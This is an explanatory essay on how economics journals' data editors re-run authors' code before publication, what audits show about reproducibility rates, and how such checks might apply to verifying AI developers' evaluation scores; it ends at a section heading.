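# Journal data editors and computational reproduction checks as a precedent for verifying AI evaluations

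## What it means to re-run a published result

Computational reproduction, or re-running a result, means trying to obtain a published result again from the data and code that first produced it. Most papers that rest on numbers now use a computer program to turn data into the estimates in their tables. When scientists first used digital computers, they tended to trust the output, as Plesser recounts in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (2018). They gave little thought to bugs, or to how hard it might be a few weeks later to work out exactly what they had run. Some journals, many of them in economics, now have an editor who arranges for someone to re-run the code before a paper is published.

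AI companies usually publish test scores when they release a model, and they have usually run the tests themselves. How well the kind of check journals do could work for those scores depends on what the check covers and on what a developer's report contains that a paper does not.

### One coefficient, three checks

Take an invented paper on a job-training course. Its authors surveyed 2,000 workers, some of whom had taken the course, and estimated the equation

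earnings = a + b × training + c × age + error

in which training equals 1 for a worker who took the course and 0 for one who did not. The coefficient b is the average gap in yearly earnings between trained and untrained workers once the equation has allowed for age. In the paper's main table, b is 1,200 dollars.

A second economist could start by running the authors' program on the authors' survey file to see whether 1,200 comes out. This is called computational reproduction. Because the analysis is unchanged, the result should be the same. The National Academies, in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), expect "near bitwise agreement" in many cases, which means a match almost to the last digit the computer stores. Judging the outcome takes no knowledge of labour economics. Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist who pioneered the practice, wrote with a co-author that "a clerk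 can do it" (quoted by Plesser). Some results vary even when nothing is wrong. A program that draws random numbers gives slightly different output each time unless its authors fix the seed, the starting value of the random sequence. Pick, Allen and colleagues (2026) note in *The SORTEE guidelines for data and code quality control* that checkers often accept a match within some tolerance.

Or she could keep the survey and change the analysis, which is called a robustness check. She might add schooling to the equation, since earnings depend on it too, or leave out a handful of very high earners. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), a large project led by the Institute for Replication, sorts such changes by what the checker alters: the control variables, the outcome, the main explanatory variable, the sample, the weights, the estimation method,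 or the way of calculating uncertainty. Suppose that adding schooling brings b down to 700. Both answers are right, the published 1,200 for workers of the same age and the new 700 for workers of the same age and schooling. The argument is about which comparison is more informative about the course. Only reasonable alternatives count, and deciding which are reasonable takes judgement. Clemens (2015), in *The Meaning of Failed Replications*, points out that it is trivial to find some specification in which a coefficient loses significance or changes sign.

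The last option is replication, which means surveying another 2,000 workers and estimating the same equation on their answers. An estimate of 1,000 would not be alarming, since a different sample gives a somewhat different number by chance. Dreber and Johannesson (2023), in *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics*, call this kind of replication direct, because the design and the analysis stay the same. A conceptual replication would test the same hypothesis in new data with a different method, such as assigning places on the course by lottery.

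Clemens distinguishes these cases by asking whether the follow-up should, on average, give exactly the same quantity as the original. The re-run should, and so should a fresh sample from the same population if one could repeat the sampling many times, but the equation with schooling in it would not be expected to. He worries about reputations, because if people say in all these cases that a paper "failed to replicate", the phrase can mean anything from a polite disagreement over method to fraud.

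Two borderline cases come up often. In the first, the checker lacks the authors' program, or the exact file they ran it on, and has to rebuild the missing part from the paper's description. Dreber and Johannesson call this recreate reproducibility and say that most forms of it border on computational reproduction. In the second, the program has a bug. If the authors' code accidentally leaves out age, for example, a re-run will give 1,200 again and count as a success, although the equation printed in the paper would give a different number. Clemens takes the printed description as the standard, so by his standard a checker who repairs the code and gets a different number has shown that the result does not hold up. Most journals take the reported number as the standard for a computational reproduction.

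### The words have moved around

Different papers in this literature give "reproducibility" and "replication" opposite meanings. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traces how this happened. From at least 1990, Claerbout required his doctoral students to leave their work so that a colleague could rebuild every figure with a single command, and he called this reproducible research. In 2006, a group of epidemiologists reserved "replication" for independent studies with new data. In 2009, a machine learning workshop paper reversed the two terms with little explanation, and other authors followed. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computer scientists, adopted the reversed meanings in 2016 for the badges it awards to papers whose code others have tested.

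The reversal had a precedent in analytical chemistry, where, as Plesser shows, "reproducibility" had long meant agreement between different laboratories. That is closer to the ACM's sense than to Claerbout's. But it left computing using the terms differently from other fields, and the ACM swapped the definitions again after discussions with a standards body. The ACM's notice *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) dates the change to mid-May 2020. A "Results Replicated" badge from before then certifies what "Results Reproduced" certifies now, namely that another team got the result with the authors' own materials. The ACM's current "replicated" means that a team built its own materials from scratch, which need not involve new data in an economist's sense.

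Economists used "replication" for several kinds of study, and Clemens found no settled definition in the field. The *American Economic Review* used the word for getting the published results from the original data and code, while other journals also used it for studies with new countries, periods or methods. Economists still call people who re-run code "replicators" and what they run a "replication package".

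From here on, computational reproduction means obtaining the reported results again from the original data and code, a robustness check means re-analysing the same data with other reasonable choices, and replication means testing the same claim with new data. These are in substance the definitions in the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). The Center had previously run several "Reproducibility projects" that collected new data, which would count as replications under these definitions. The replication package keeps its usual name, although it is used for reproduction.

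### What authors deposit and who looks at it

A replication package is the set of files that lets a stranger repeat the computation. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* (February 2026 version) lists the contents. The package normally includes both raw data and analysis data. In a survey study, for example, the raw data would be the answers as they came in, and the analysis data would be the file the regression uses, after the authors have removed incomplete answers and adjusted earnings for inflation. The package also includes the code that turns the raw data into the analysis data and the code that produces the tables and figures. The Association requires the code that prepares the analysis data even from authors who cannot share the raw data. It also encourages a master script, a single file that runs all the others in order, much as Claerbout wanted.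 Authors who ran their own survey or experiment add the questionnaire or the instructions.

The README explains the rest of the files. It gives the source of every dataset and how an outsider can obtain it, including the cost and waiting time. It lists the software versions, hardware and expected running time, gives the steps in order, and identifies which program produces each table or figure. It must also disclose anything missing, such as data that the authors may use but may not share. A licence permits others to use the files for checking. Several economics journals share these requirements as a set of sixteen short rules, the *Data and Code Availability Standard* of December 2022, and the Social Science Data Editors' *template README* gives authors a document to fill in. The template recommends using few scripts, automating them, and including manual steps only when they are unavoidable.

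The data editor is the journal officer who enforces the policy. At the Royal Economic Society's two journals, the data editor oversees the replication policy and coordinates the team that re-runs the code of every conditionally accepted article, according to the society's page *The RES Data Editor*. Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University has held the equivalent post at the American Economic Association since 2018, according to the AEA Data Editor's website. His job also includes reproducibility checks.

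Outside economics, the data editor's role varies. Dryad's *The importance of the Data Editor* (2026) describes a wider job, in which the editor reviews data and code for completeness and format, verifies the metadata (the descriptions of what each variable means) and makes sure that the data support the conclusions. Its example is the American Astronomical Society, whose data editors look at more than 85% of submitted manuscripts. In ecology and evolutionary biology, Pick and colleagues insist that data editors are there to help authors, not to act as gatekeepers. They also distinguish completeness checks from computational reproduction. In a completeness check, an editor confirms, without running anything, that a package contains what it should. Computational reproduction requires, at a minimum, that all the data and code are present and that the code runs without error in a clean workspace,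 on a machine with none of the authors' leftover files or settings.

### The parts of an AI evaluation report

AI developers present a model's test results in an evaluation report, which they often call a system card. Suppose a report gives a score of 78% on 500 programming tasks. To understand that score, a reader needs to know which version of the model was tested, what the tasks were, what software ran them, how each answer was graded, and how the grades were combined into a percentage.

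Names alone do not establish which model and test set an evaluation used. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that appears in different sources as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Only the second name identifies a dated version. Similarly, a score reported for MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, may come from a smaller selection named MATH-500.

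The harness is the software that feeds each item to the model, provides tools if the task calls for them, such as a place to run code, and collects the answers. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the evaluation harness, which administers the test, from the agent harness, which lets the model call tools and act on the results. Here, "harness" means both. When a developer tests an agent, the score depends on both the model and its harness, so a different harness may well give a different score. Changing the settings may also change the score. These include the wording of the prompt, the permitted length of the answer, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network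 of governments, uses "protocol" for the full set of procedures, from choosing the items to scoring the answers.

The grader determines whether an answer passes. For programming tasks, it can be a program that runs tests on the submitted code. For essays or advice, it is often a second AI model with a scoring guide, and sometimes a person. Anthropic warns that AI graders are non-deterministic, so they can give the same answer two different grades.

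In the final step, the score depends on how evaluators combine the grades. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so evaluators often let it try each task several times. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed, written pass^k, is p^k. With p = 0.75 and three attempts, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%, although both accurately summarise the same behaviour.

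The parts line up with those of an empirical paper roughly as follows.

| Empirical paper | AI evaluation report |
|---|---|
| Data | Test items, and the model's recorded answers to them |
| Code for cleaning and analysis | Harness and grader |
| Software environment: versions, packages, hardware | Prompt wording, temperature, answer length, tools, version of any grading model |
| Reported table | Reported score |
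| No counterpart | The model under test |

The first row needs a qualification, because an evaluation's data include the model's answers as well as the test items. In the training example, the data have already been collected, so nobody has to find the 2,000 workers again to recompute b. In an evaluation, the run log stores each item, the model's answer and the grade. An outsider with the log and the grader can recompute the score without running the model, and this is the closest parallel to what a data editor's team does. But the outsider is then trusting the logged answers, and has to put the questions to the model again to check that it really gives such answers.

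Clemens counts giving the same students the same exam a second time as verifying the original result. By that reasoning, running the same items on the same model again is a reproduction, even though the answers will be new. Changing the prompt or the harness is then a robustness check, and writing new items to test the same ability is a replication. The standard for a match has to be looser, however. If a model has a 75% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and tries each task once, its total score has a standard deviation of a little over 4 percentage points, so two faithful runs could easily produce scores of 71% and 79%.

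The model is the one part of an AI evaluation with no counterpart in an economics replication package. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so the package can include them and anyone with enough hardware can run the test. But outsiders can use most of the leading models only by sending questions through an online service run by the developer, who decides who has access, which version answers and when to retire that version. By contrast, once an economist has deposited her data, the re-run will still work even if she loses interest in the paper or leaves the profession. There is also less agreement about what an AI developer should hand over. Economics journals have their sixteen rules, whereas the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in early 2026 that consistent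 practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

All this matters more because the people who run the tests have a stake in the outcome. A high score helps to sell a model, and a reassuring result on a safety test helps to justify releasing it. Economists also want their findings to stand, but a data editor has no stake in the result, and usually nobody in that position checks an evaluation report before it is published. The problem can arise without dishonesty. The developer picks the tests, the prompts and the number of attempts, and decides when to stop adjusting the harness. Each choice can be defensible and still push the score up, and outsiders have disputed some developers' scores. The International Network calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI for businesses and governments. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026)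 argue in *Position* that any machine learning experiment that only a paper's authors can run is a weak spot for verification. They suggest that authors who cannot release their code or models should at least give reviewers the experiment logs, the results files and the code that computes the metric, so that reviewers can recompute the reported figure. They concede that an author could forge the results files.

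## How journals check code before publication

### One paper at the American Economic Association

In July 2019, the economist Arthur Seibold submitted a paper to the *American Economic Review* about why so many Germans retire at exactly the normal retirement age. After one round of revision, the editor conditionally accepted it in June 2020. At a journal that does not check code, little more than copy-editing would have remained. Seibold still had to assemble a replication package, which he sent in August. The data editor asked for changes to it in October, and the journal gave final acceptance in December.

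The American Economic Association publishes the *Review* along with other journals. The Association's data editor, Lars Vilhuber, runs the checks from a lab at Cornell University. Some details have changed since Seibold's paper was checked. The current steps are in the *AEA Jira workflow*, the Labor Dynamics Institute's manual for the lab's staff.

After conditional acceptance, the authors send the editorial office their manuscript and a form identifying where they deposited the package. Most use the Association's repository, but any archive that can be trusted to keep the files is acceptable. Vilhuber (2025), in *Best Practices for Reproducible Science*, rules out personal websites and GitHub, where many researchers store their working code. Authors who cannot publish their data state whether they can give the data editor a private copy. The office then passes the manuscript to the lab,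 where a supervisor chooses a student to work on it based on how complex the package is, which software the student knows and how urgent the case is, for instance because an author will soon come up for tenure.

Before running anything, the student writes a preliminary report on whether the README is clear and complete enough to work from, whether the lab can get all the data, and whether it has the software and computing power. Much of the work on the data concerns provenance, the README's account of where the data came from. The American Economic Association does not generally accept a promise to supply data "upon request" when the authors themselves would approve the request. The student also copies each manuscript's code into its own version-controlled folder so that the lab can later see what the authors changed between rounds.

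Next the student sets up the software and runs the code. According to the Labor Dynamics Institute, this "almost always involves some debugging". If the debugging takes too long or fails, the lab returns the package with an account of what the student tried, but it does not rewrite the authors' code. If no data are available, the student checks the package only by reading it. Vilhuber reports that about a dozen times a year, a third party reruns the code instead.

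If the code works, the student compares the tables and figures it produces with those in the manuscript. The lab expects every result to match to the last decimal unless the README gives a reason to expect a difference, such as a simulation that draws random numbers. In the invented job-training paper, 1,201 dollars in place of 1,200 would count as a discrepancy, even though no reader would care. This strictness makes the job easier to delegate, because the student never has to decide whether a difference matters to the economics.

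The report goes to the authors with one of four decisions. The data editor can accept the package, or accept it subject to small changes that don't require running the code again. A conditional acceptance means the package or the manuscript needs substantive changes, and the lab will review everything again, perhaps re-running the code. Revise-and-resubmit is for problems that cast doubt on the results, and the paper may go back to the journal's editor or the referees. Vilhuber always talks to the editor before choosing this option. It is extremely rare and, as of 2024, had never led to a final rejection.

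The AEA Data Editor's *What to expect next* tells authors that the lab does all this without contacting them. The student therefore has only the written instructions to work from, like any later reader. The authors see the report, make changes and resubmit, and they repeat this until the package is acceptable. The paper becomes "forthcoming" only after that.

Most of the data editor's power comes from this timing. By the time of the check, the authors have satisfied the referees and have an editor who wants to publish their paper. Fixing the code is much easier for them than starting again at another journal, so the data editor can get what he asks for without threatening rejection. Authors can correct the manuscript as well as the package, so a paper with a faulty table can go ahead once the table is fixed. The absence of rejections therefore does not mean that the lab never finds a wrong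 number. AI developers publish their evaluation reports themselves, so they never depend on a journal's acceptance in this way.

### From posting code to running it

The American Economic Association's first availability policy for data and code dates from 2004, and *Previous AEA Data and Code Availability Policies* lists it as in force from 2005 until 10 July 2019. Authors had to provide their data and code, but readers had to find out for themselves whether the code worked.

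Readers had little reason to replicate published results. Sebastian Galiani of the University of Maryland and his co-authors found that replication was difficult because the data and software that authors had posted were very hard to use. In their survey of journal editors, almost all said they would in principle publish a study that overturned an earlier result, but only 29% said they would consider one that confirmed it. An economist who spent weeks getting someone else's program to run, and then got the published number, would have had few journals to send the result to. Most of the effort went into papers that people considered important, so the rest were largely unexamined. Galiani and his co-authors proposed that journals replicate papers themselves, after acceptance and before publication.

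The Association now does something close to this. It appointed Vilhuber in 2018 and replaced the old policy in July 2019, and his lab began processing papers that September. Checking code before publication avoids both problems Galiani described. The journal pays the student whatever the result, so the student has no financial reason to prefer a discrepancy to a confirmation. The people who understand the code best are also still available, and they badly want the check to succeed. Five years after publication, the author may have forgotten what the program did, and the research assistant who wrote it may have left the profession.

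### What the lab has done and what it costs

The AEA Data Editor counts about 2,791 manuscripts received since 2018 and 4,470 reports written. The lab now handles about 400 articles a year, and most papers go through no more than two rounds. Dividing reports by manuscripts would not give a reliable average number of rounds, because these totals are inconsistent with earlier ones. In April 2025, Vilhuber gave totals of 2,389 manuscripts and 4,440 reports, and 400 further manuscripts cannot have produced only 30 further reports. He or his staff must have changed how they count manuscripts or reports.

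Undergraduates do almost all the checking, and 201 have taken part so far. Most come from Cornell, and some have no connection with its economics department. The lab recruits a new group every four months and trains each student for about 20 hours in running code, using version control, tracing where data came from and reporting objectively. This fits fairly well with Claerbout's remark that a clerk can reproduce a result, although only designated approvers can sign off a report.

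The American Economic Association's audited *Financial Statements and Supplementary Information* list the cost of the "data editor project" as $373,268 in 2025, down from $397,481 in 2024. At 400 articles a year, that comes to between $930 and $1,000 an article. A full re-run costs more, because some of those articles get only a brief look and Cornell contributes tuition waivers and all the computing time. The accounts also exclude the authors' own hours.

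The project took up only about 3% of the Association's operating expenses in 2025, but Vilhuber expects the Association to cut his budget in the coming years. The Association's operations lost about $955,000 in 2025, although investment returns of $9.6 million more than covered the loss. If a society with net assets of over $60 million may cut back on checking code, less wealthy publishers will probably find it harder to start. Vilhuber says he cannot use his budget to support similar work at less prominent journals. About ten social science data editors meet monthly to coordinate their procedures, but the meeting has no funding.

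Vilhuber's team also applies the policy to its own work. Vilhuber and Sachdev (2025) deposited the code and data behind the data editor's annual report for 2024 in the Association's repository.

### Checks that stop short of a full re-run

The 4,470 reports include 573 on *Papers and Proceedings*, the Association's yearly volume of short conference papers. For these, a student opens the deposit and fills in a form covering such things as the title, the summary, the format of the README and whether any files are still zipped. If everything required is there, the Labor Dynamics Institute has the student send a standard message stating that "no computational verification was conducted". A reader may therefore be the first person to run the code, as under the old policy. The authors must still comply with the full policy, and the AEA Data Editor's *Preparing Replication Packages for 2026 AEA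 Papers and Proceedings* warns that they will have to fix any error a reader finds later.

*Management Science*, a journal of the professional society INFORMS, has used an approach between this and a full re-run. Since June 2019, it has required packages for newly submitted papers that use data or code. *Reflections on the Last Six Years as Editor-in-Chief of Management Science* (Simchi-Levi, 2023) reports that the journal's code and data editor, Ben Greiner, and three associate editors had reviewed more than 730 packages by November 2023. They looked for missing parts and, when they had data to run the code on, checked that it finished without an error. They did not compare its output with the paper because the team lacked the capacity (Management Science, 2023). For the job-training paper, such a check would establish that the program runs, but not whether it prints 1,200.

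| Check | Reads the documentation | Runs the code | Compares output with the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Papers and Proceedings* | Against a checklist | No | No |
| *Management Science*, in-house review to 2023 | Yes | Where possible | No |
| The Association's peer-reviewed journals | Yes | Where possible | Yes, to the last decimal |

The team at *Management Science* most often had to ask authors for better documentation, such as a list explaining the variables or instructions for building the dataset. Sometimes part of the code was missing. The reviewers could test the code in 64% of packages, and about a third of the code they tested had problems. Missing data was one obstacle to testing. Only 52% of the packages for papers with data contained all the data needed, because the other authors had relied on proprietary sources. The journal began asking those authors more often for a sample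 or an artificial dataset with the same structure, which helped raise the share of packages it could test from 60% to 68%. Reviewers can use an artificial dataset to find code that crashes, but not to confirm published numbers.

First submissions have improved. The share the journal accepted without revision rose from 28% to 43%, and the share needing two or more rounds fell from 19% in the first two years to about 10%. Reviewers becoming more lenient would produce the same trend, so the fall in code errors is better evidence. Among packages the team could test, the share with errors fell from 38% in the first two years to 28% in the year to May 2023. Simchi-Levi adds that some authors told him they now prepare their code and data from the start of a project.

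In 5% of the papers, authors revising their packages found problems that required changes to the paper itself, all of them minor, such as typos and rounding errors. The share of papers with errors may be higher, because the team did not compare results and could count only the errors that authors caught. To find out how many results could be reproduced, Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility in Management Science*, had to recruit more than 700 outside reviewers.

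An early record of the stricter kind of check comes from the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science*, which re-ran authors' packages before publication. Nicholas Eubank reported in 2016 that only 4 of 24 had needed no modification. That is 17%, compared with the 43% that *Management Science* came to accept in the first round. The lower rate does not necessarily mean that political scientists were sloppier, because a first-round pass rate depends as much on how strict the check is as on the quality of the packages. A package has more ways to fail when somebody compares its output with the paper. Eubank's packages also came from earlier years, when fewer authors expected anyone to run their code. With only 24 packages, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 5% and 37%, even if they were a random sample.

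Political science still has no common format for replication packages. In his talk *Replication reflections*, the political scientist Macartan Humphreys describes the field's packages as ad hoc collections, kept in many places and in many file structures, with no automatic verification.

### Queues and fees

Even the lighter check at *Management Science* became too much work for its reviewers. Over the first few years, a package took about 30 days on average, 14 with Greiner's team and 16 with the authors. The median was only 16 days in total, so a minority of difficult packages must have taken much longer. As the number of packages grew, the average total time rose from about 24 days in the first two years to 36 in the year to November 2023. The journal had already reported a backlog that May.

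By 2025, the backlog was holding up publication. In his editorial *Reinforcing Research Transparency at Management Science*, the new editor-in-chief, Christoph Loch, described a growing number of papers that the journal had accepted in principle but could not put online until somebody had verified their packages. He concluded that volunteers could no longer cope. The journal brought in cascad, a non-profit agency that certifies code and data, and on 1 August 2025 it began charging $79 for each new submission to help pay for the checks. Holding papers until they are verified gets careless authors to fix their code, but when there is a backlog it also delays careful authors, whose papers wait just as long to be checked.

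Management Science's *Submission Fee FAQ* (2025) gives two practical reasons for charging a fee at submission rather than on acceptance. With a fee on acceptance, the papers already in the queue would have used up money without bringing any in, and the fee for each paper would have had to be much higher. In 2022, the journal received 4,200 submissions and accepted 430 papers, so a fee on acceptance would have to be roughly ten times as large to raise the same amount. But under the submission fee, authors whose papers the journal rejects help pay for checks that those papers never receive, and they get no refund even if an editor rejects the paper without sending it to referees. Members of INFORMS and authors in poorer countries pay nothing, and anyone else can claim hardship without giving an explanation.

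If every author had paid, those 4,200 submissions would have brought in about $330,000, or $770 for each accepted paper. The journal set the fee to cover its expected costs even after the waivers, so it presumably expects to spend less than that. Its figure and the Association's both suggest that a journal can check a typical paper for around a thousand dollars or less, if it has a steady supply of papers and of people with modest training. The figures are of little use for estimating the cost of checking something that needs weeks of computing time, which Cornell currently donates.

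At *Management Science*, failing to share data and code does not always block publication. Under the journal's *Code and Data Disclosure Policy* (2019), last revised in April 2026, authors with sensitive or proprietary data can propose another way of disclosing what they did. The editor handling the paper then weighs the benefit of enforcing the policy against the loss from blocking an important paper. This discretion is reasonable for a study of patients' records, but it also means that the more a journal wants a paper, the stronger the case for an exception becomes.

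### Objections from authors and editors

Tim Salmon took over as editor of *Economic Inquiry* in 2021 and soon decided to require replication packages. Many of the people he consulted were against it. Salmon writes in *Replication Packages for Journals* that one common worry was that competitors would copy the work. An economist may spend months finding and merging datasets, and may hope to get several more papers out of the result. Salmon thought the best answer came from the economist Guido Imbens, who remarked that a theorist could make the same complaint about publishing a proof. A proof may also take months and contain techniques worth keeping secret, yet no journal prints a theorem and lets its author withhold the proof.

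Others told Salmon that the requirement would burden authors and drive them to other journals. He had little evidence on this. After a little less than a year, submissions to *Economic Inquiry* had fallen slightly, but he could think of other explanations. He also expected the problem to shrink as more journals adopted similar rules, and those that held out to attract the authors who had something to hide. He thinks most of the burden comes from leaving the work until the end. Early in his career, he did much of his data work by hand, and when a referee asked for a different regression, he first had to work out what he had done originally. Such changes have been much quicker since he began putting everything in scripts. This is a good argument for authors starting a project now, but it does little to help an author with a conditional acceptance and three years of undocumented files.

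Salmon argues that journals should require authors to post their files because most do not do so voluntarily, and an author who posted an archive to win over an editor could remove it once the paper was out. He is more cautious about re-running the code, and writes that certifying that authors can reproduce their own results is "not really all that useful on its own". He sees at least as much value in the full record of how they cleaned and combined the data, because a later researcher who gets a different answer can use it to find where the two analyses diverged. On that view, the reading that the Association's students do before they run any code matters as much as comparing the numbers afterwards.

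*Reinforcing Reproducibility and Replicability* (2023), the introduction to a collection of essays on the subject, also questions whether journals should be the ones to run these checks. Journals see a project only at its end, when the researchers have made every decision and may have forgotten some of them. Data editors have leverage at that stage, but problems are harder to fix.

Both publishers have since added a step earlier in the process. *Management Science* now requires authors to disclose at submission who collected, cleaned and analysed the data, and when. In August 2026, the American Economic Association announced a partnership with Refine, whose AI tool looks for technical mistakes in papers that have received an invitation to revise or are under serious consideration for one. Rousseau (2026) told members in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements* that the editors will not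 use the tool to judge a paper's importance, and that authors can act on whichever suggestions they find useful. But authors must meet the requirements in the data editor's report before the paper can be published.

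## How often published results can be reproduced

Data editors' records cover packages that authors could still repair, so they are little evidence about papers already in print. Economists rarely publish re-runs of printed papers. *The Reproducibility of Economics Research* (Herbert, Kingi and colleagues, 2021) cites a count in which only 0.1% of the 126,505 articles in the top 50 economics journals between 1974 and 2014 were replications. Most of the evidence comes from audits, in which an outside team tries to reproduce the printed numbers in a whole set of published papers.

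Success rates in these audits range from about 7% to 95%. Much of the spread comes from differences in which papers each team counted and how close a match it required, though economists' code has probably also improved since the first audit in the 1980s.

### The early audits

Dewald, Thursby and Anderson (1986) spent two years collecting programs and data from authors published in the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*. They concluded in *Replication in Empirical Economics* that inadvertent errors were commonplace in published articles. Later papers give different figures for how many of the first 54 articles under the journal's new data policy Dewald and colleagues reproduced. Fišar and colleagues report four, out of only eight that came with usable materials. Chang and Li (2017), in *Is Economics Research Replicable?*, report seven, presumably because they count looser matches.

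B. D. McCullough and two co-authors returned to the same journal in 2006, when it had an archive. Only 62 of the 186 articles that should have had data and code in the archive did.

Chang and Li tested 67 macroeconomics papers from 13 journals. They deliberately used a loose standard to find an upper bound on the reproduction rate. A paper passed if its authors' files produced its main conclusion, even if the exact numbers differed. For example, if a paper estimated that an extra dollar of government spending adds two dollars to national output, any result above one dollar counted as a success.

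Paul Gertler, Sebastian Galiani and Mauricio Romero looked at 203 studies from 2016, having excluded papers with restricted data from the start. They tried to reproduce each paper's final tables from the authors' analysis data and, separately, from the raw data. Their results are in *Open science in development engineering a new model for replication*, a page from BITSS, a research transparency centre at Berkeley.

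Herbert and colleagues had undergraduates try to reproduce results published in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*. The students could use only the materials posted on the journal's website and could not ask the authors questions. The journal had required data and code since it began in 2009, but nobody there systematically ran the code in the years studied. The final counts are in the Labor Dynamics Institute's *Post-publication Replication* and replace those in the 2021 working paper.

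| Audit | Sample | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Dewald and colleagues, 1986 | 54 articles in one journal | 4 (7%), or 7 (13%) by a looser count |
| McCullough and colleagues, 2006 | 186 articles in the same journal, 1996–2002 | 14 (8%), or 23% of the 62 with files |
| Chang and Li, 2017 | 67 macroeconomics papers, 2008–2013 | 22 (33%) alone; 29 of 59 (49%) with authors' help |
| Gertler and colleagues, 2018 | 203 papers without restricted data, 2016 | 37% from analysis data, 14% from raw data |
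| Herbert and colleagues, 2024 | 152 articles in one journal that students could attempt | 68 (45%) fully, 66 more (43%) in part |

The rows of the table are hard to compare, so it is unclear how much progress they show. Chang and Li recalculated their own result to match the conditions of the earlier audits. Of the 38 papers whose files they had, they reproduced 22 (58%) without help from authors, against McCullough's 23%. With help, they reproduced 29 (76%), against 13% for Dewald and colleagues. But Chang and Li accepted looser matches than McCullough did and drew on different journals, so progress can't account for all of the difference.

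The journal's reproduction rate in the last row depends on which articles are included and whether partial reproductions count. The students reproduced 134 of 152 articles at least in part, which is 88%. But they had set aside 122 other articles because the data were confidential or proprietary, or because they would have had to obtain the data themselves. If those articles are included and only full reproductions count, the rate is 68 of 274, or 25%.

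Professional verifiers also fail to reproduce many papers, so inexperience is probably not the main reason for failures. Menkveld (2023) reports that verifiers at cascad, the agency that *Management Science* later brought in, cannot reproduce the findings of about a third of papers. Some of those papers were presumably not yet published, so their authors may have fixed them afterwards. Fišar and colleagues describe a similar result from a finance project in which many teams of researchers analysed the same data. Checkers tried to reproduce 1,008 hypothesis tests from the teams' 168 packages. They fully reproduced 52% and reproduced another 11% with small differences. Because the teams all used the same data, missing data is unlikely to explain the remaining failures.

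### A sample from 62 journals

The five audits in the table all looked at economics, and three of them at a single journal. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) aimed to represent a much wider range of research. It was part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US military's research agency, DARPA, to develop automated ways of judging how far to trust a research claim. The study used a stratified random sample of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from economics to education. Each paper had to report a statistically significant result supporting a claim in its abstract.

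The team first looked for data in the papers, the journals' websites, public repositories and the authors' pages, then emailed the corresponding author for anything missing. For 144 papers, or 24%, the authors made their data available. For another 38, the team obtained the original source and rebuilt the dataset from it. Volunteer analysts assessed 143 of these 182 papers.

A claim counted as precisely reproduced if every statistic the analysts checked, such as the sample size, the coefficient and the p-value, matched the published value. It counted as approximately reproduced if the effects were within 15% of the original and the p-values within 0.05. For the job-training paper, any coefficient between 1,020 and 1,380 dollars would have been close enough. The margin for p-values is generous, because a p-value could go from 0.02 to 0.06, crossing the usual threshold for statistical significance,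 and still pass.

By these rules, 53.6% of the assessed papers (76.6 papers) reproduced precisely and 73.5% (105.0) reproduced at least approximately. The counts can be fractional because the analysts tested several claims in some papers and weighted them equally within each paper, so a paper with three successes out of four claims adds 0.75 to the count. Where more than one team tested the same claim, the project used the result closest to the original, which will have raised the rates a little.

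The rates depended heavily on what materials the analysts had. The following breakdown comes from the accepted manuscript, which covers 145 assessed papers and has slightly different totals.

| Materials the analysts had | Papers | Precise | At least approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83.2 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Authors' data only | 22.1 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Original source only | 39.7 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

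An analyst with data but no code had to write a new program from the description in the paper. The new program often gave roughly the published result, but much less often the exact one. An analyst with only the original source data also had to guess how the authors had cleaned it. A failure in the bottom row may therefore mean that the paper's description was too vague or that the analyst misread it, even if the authors' own program would have produced the published number. Only the top row is close to what a data editor's team does. Even there, only 62.6% of papers were "push-button" reproducible, with the analyst doing little more than running the code.

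Data availability varied more across fields than success rates did. Miske and colleagues obtained authors' data for 54% of papers in political science and 39% in economics, but only 14.5% in the other four fields combined, including 3% in education. They reproduced results at least approximately for 83% of the papers they tested in political science, 72.5% in economics and 65% in the other fields. The average for the social sciences therefore comes disproportionately from the two fields where data sharing is most common.

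### Choosing the denominator

About 105 papers in this study reproduced at least approximately. That is 73.5% of the 143 papers assessed, or 17.5% of the 600 papers sampled. The second figure is lower because its denominator includes the 457 papers that were not assessed.

The higher figure measures accuracy, meaning how often a paper's numbers can be reproduced when somebody is able to test them. It also estimates the accuracy of the untested papers if they are similar to the tested ones, but they may not be. An author who keeps tidy files is probably both more willing to share them and more likely to have copied the right number into the table.

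The lower figure measures verifiability. A reader who picked a paper at random from these journals and put in about as much effort as Miske and colleagues did would have a 17.5% chance of confirming its result. The team never tested most of the other 82.5% of papers, so the figure does not show that they contain errors.

The true share of the 600 papers whose numbers would reproduce could lie anywhere from 17.5%, if all 457 untested papers would have failed, to 94% (562 papers), if all of them would have succeeded. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the untested papers.

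The lower figure, 17.5%, also depends on how much work the team did, and a better-funded project could have raised it without any change by the authors. The team's analysts did not assess 39 of the datasets it had obtained. The team also counted restricted data as unavailable, although readers could sometimes apply for access.

The choice of denominator would matter just as much for AI evaluation reports. Suppose a developer lets outsiders test a tenth of its scores, and they confirm nearly all of the scores they test. The developer could truthfully advertise a success rate close to 100%, even though nobody had checked the other 90%.

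### Nearly 500 packages at *Management Science*

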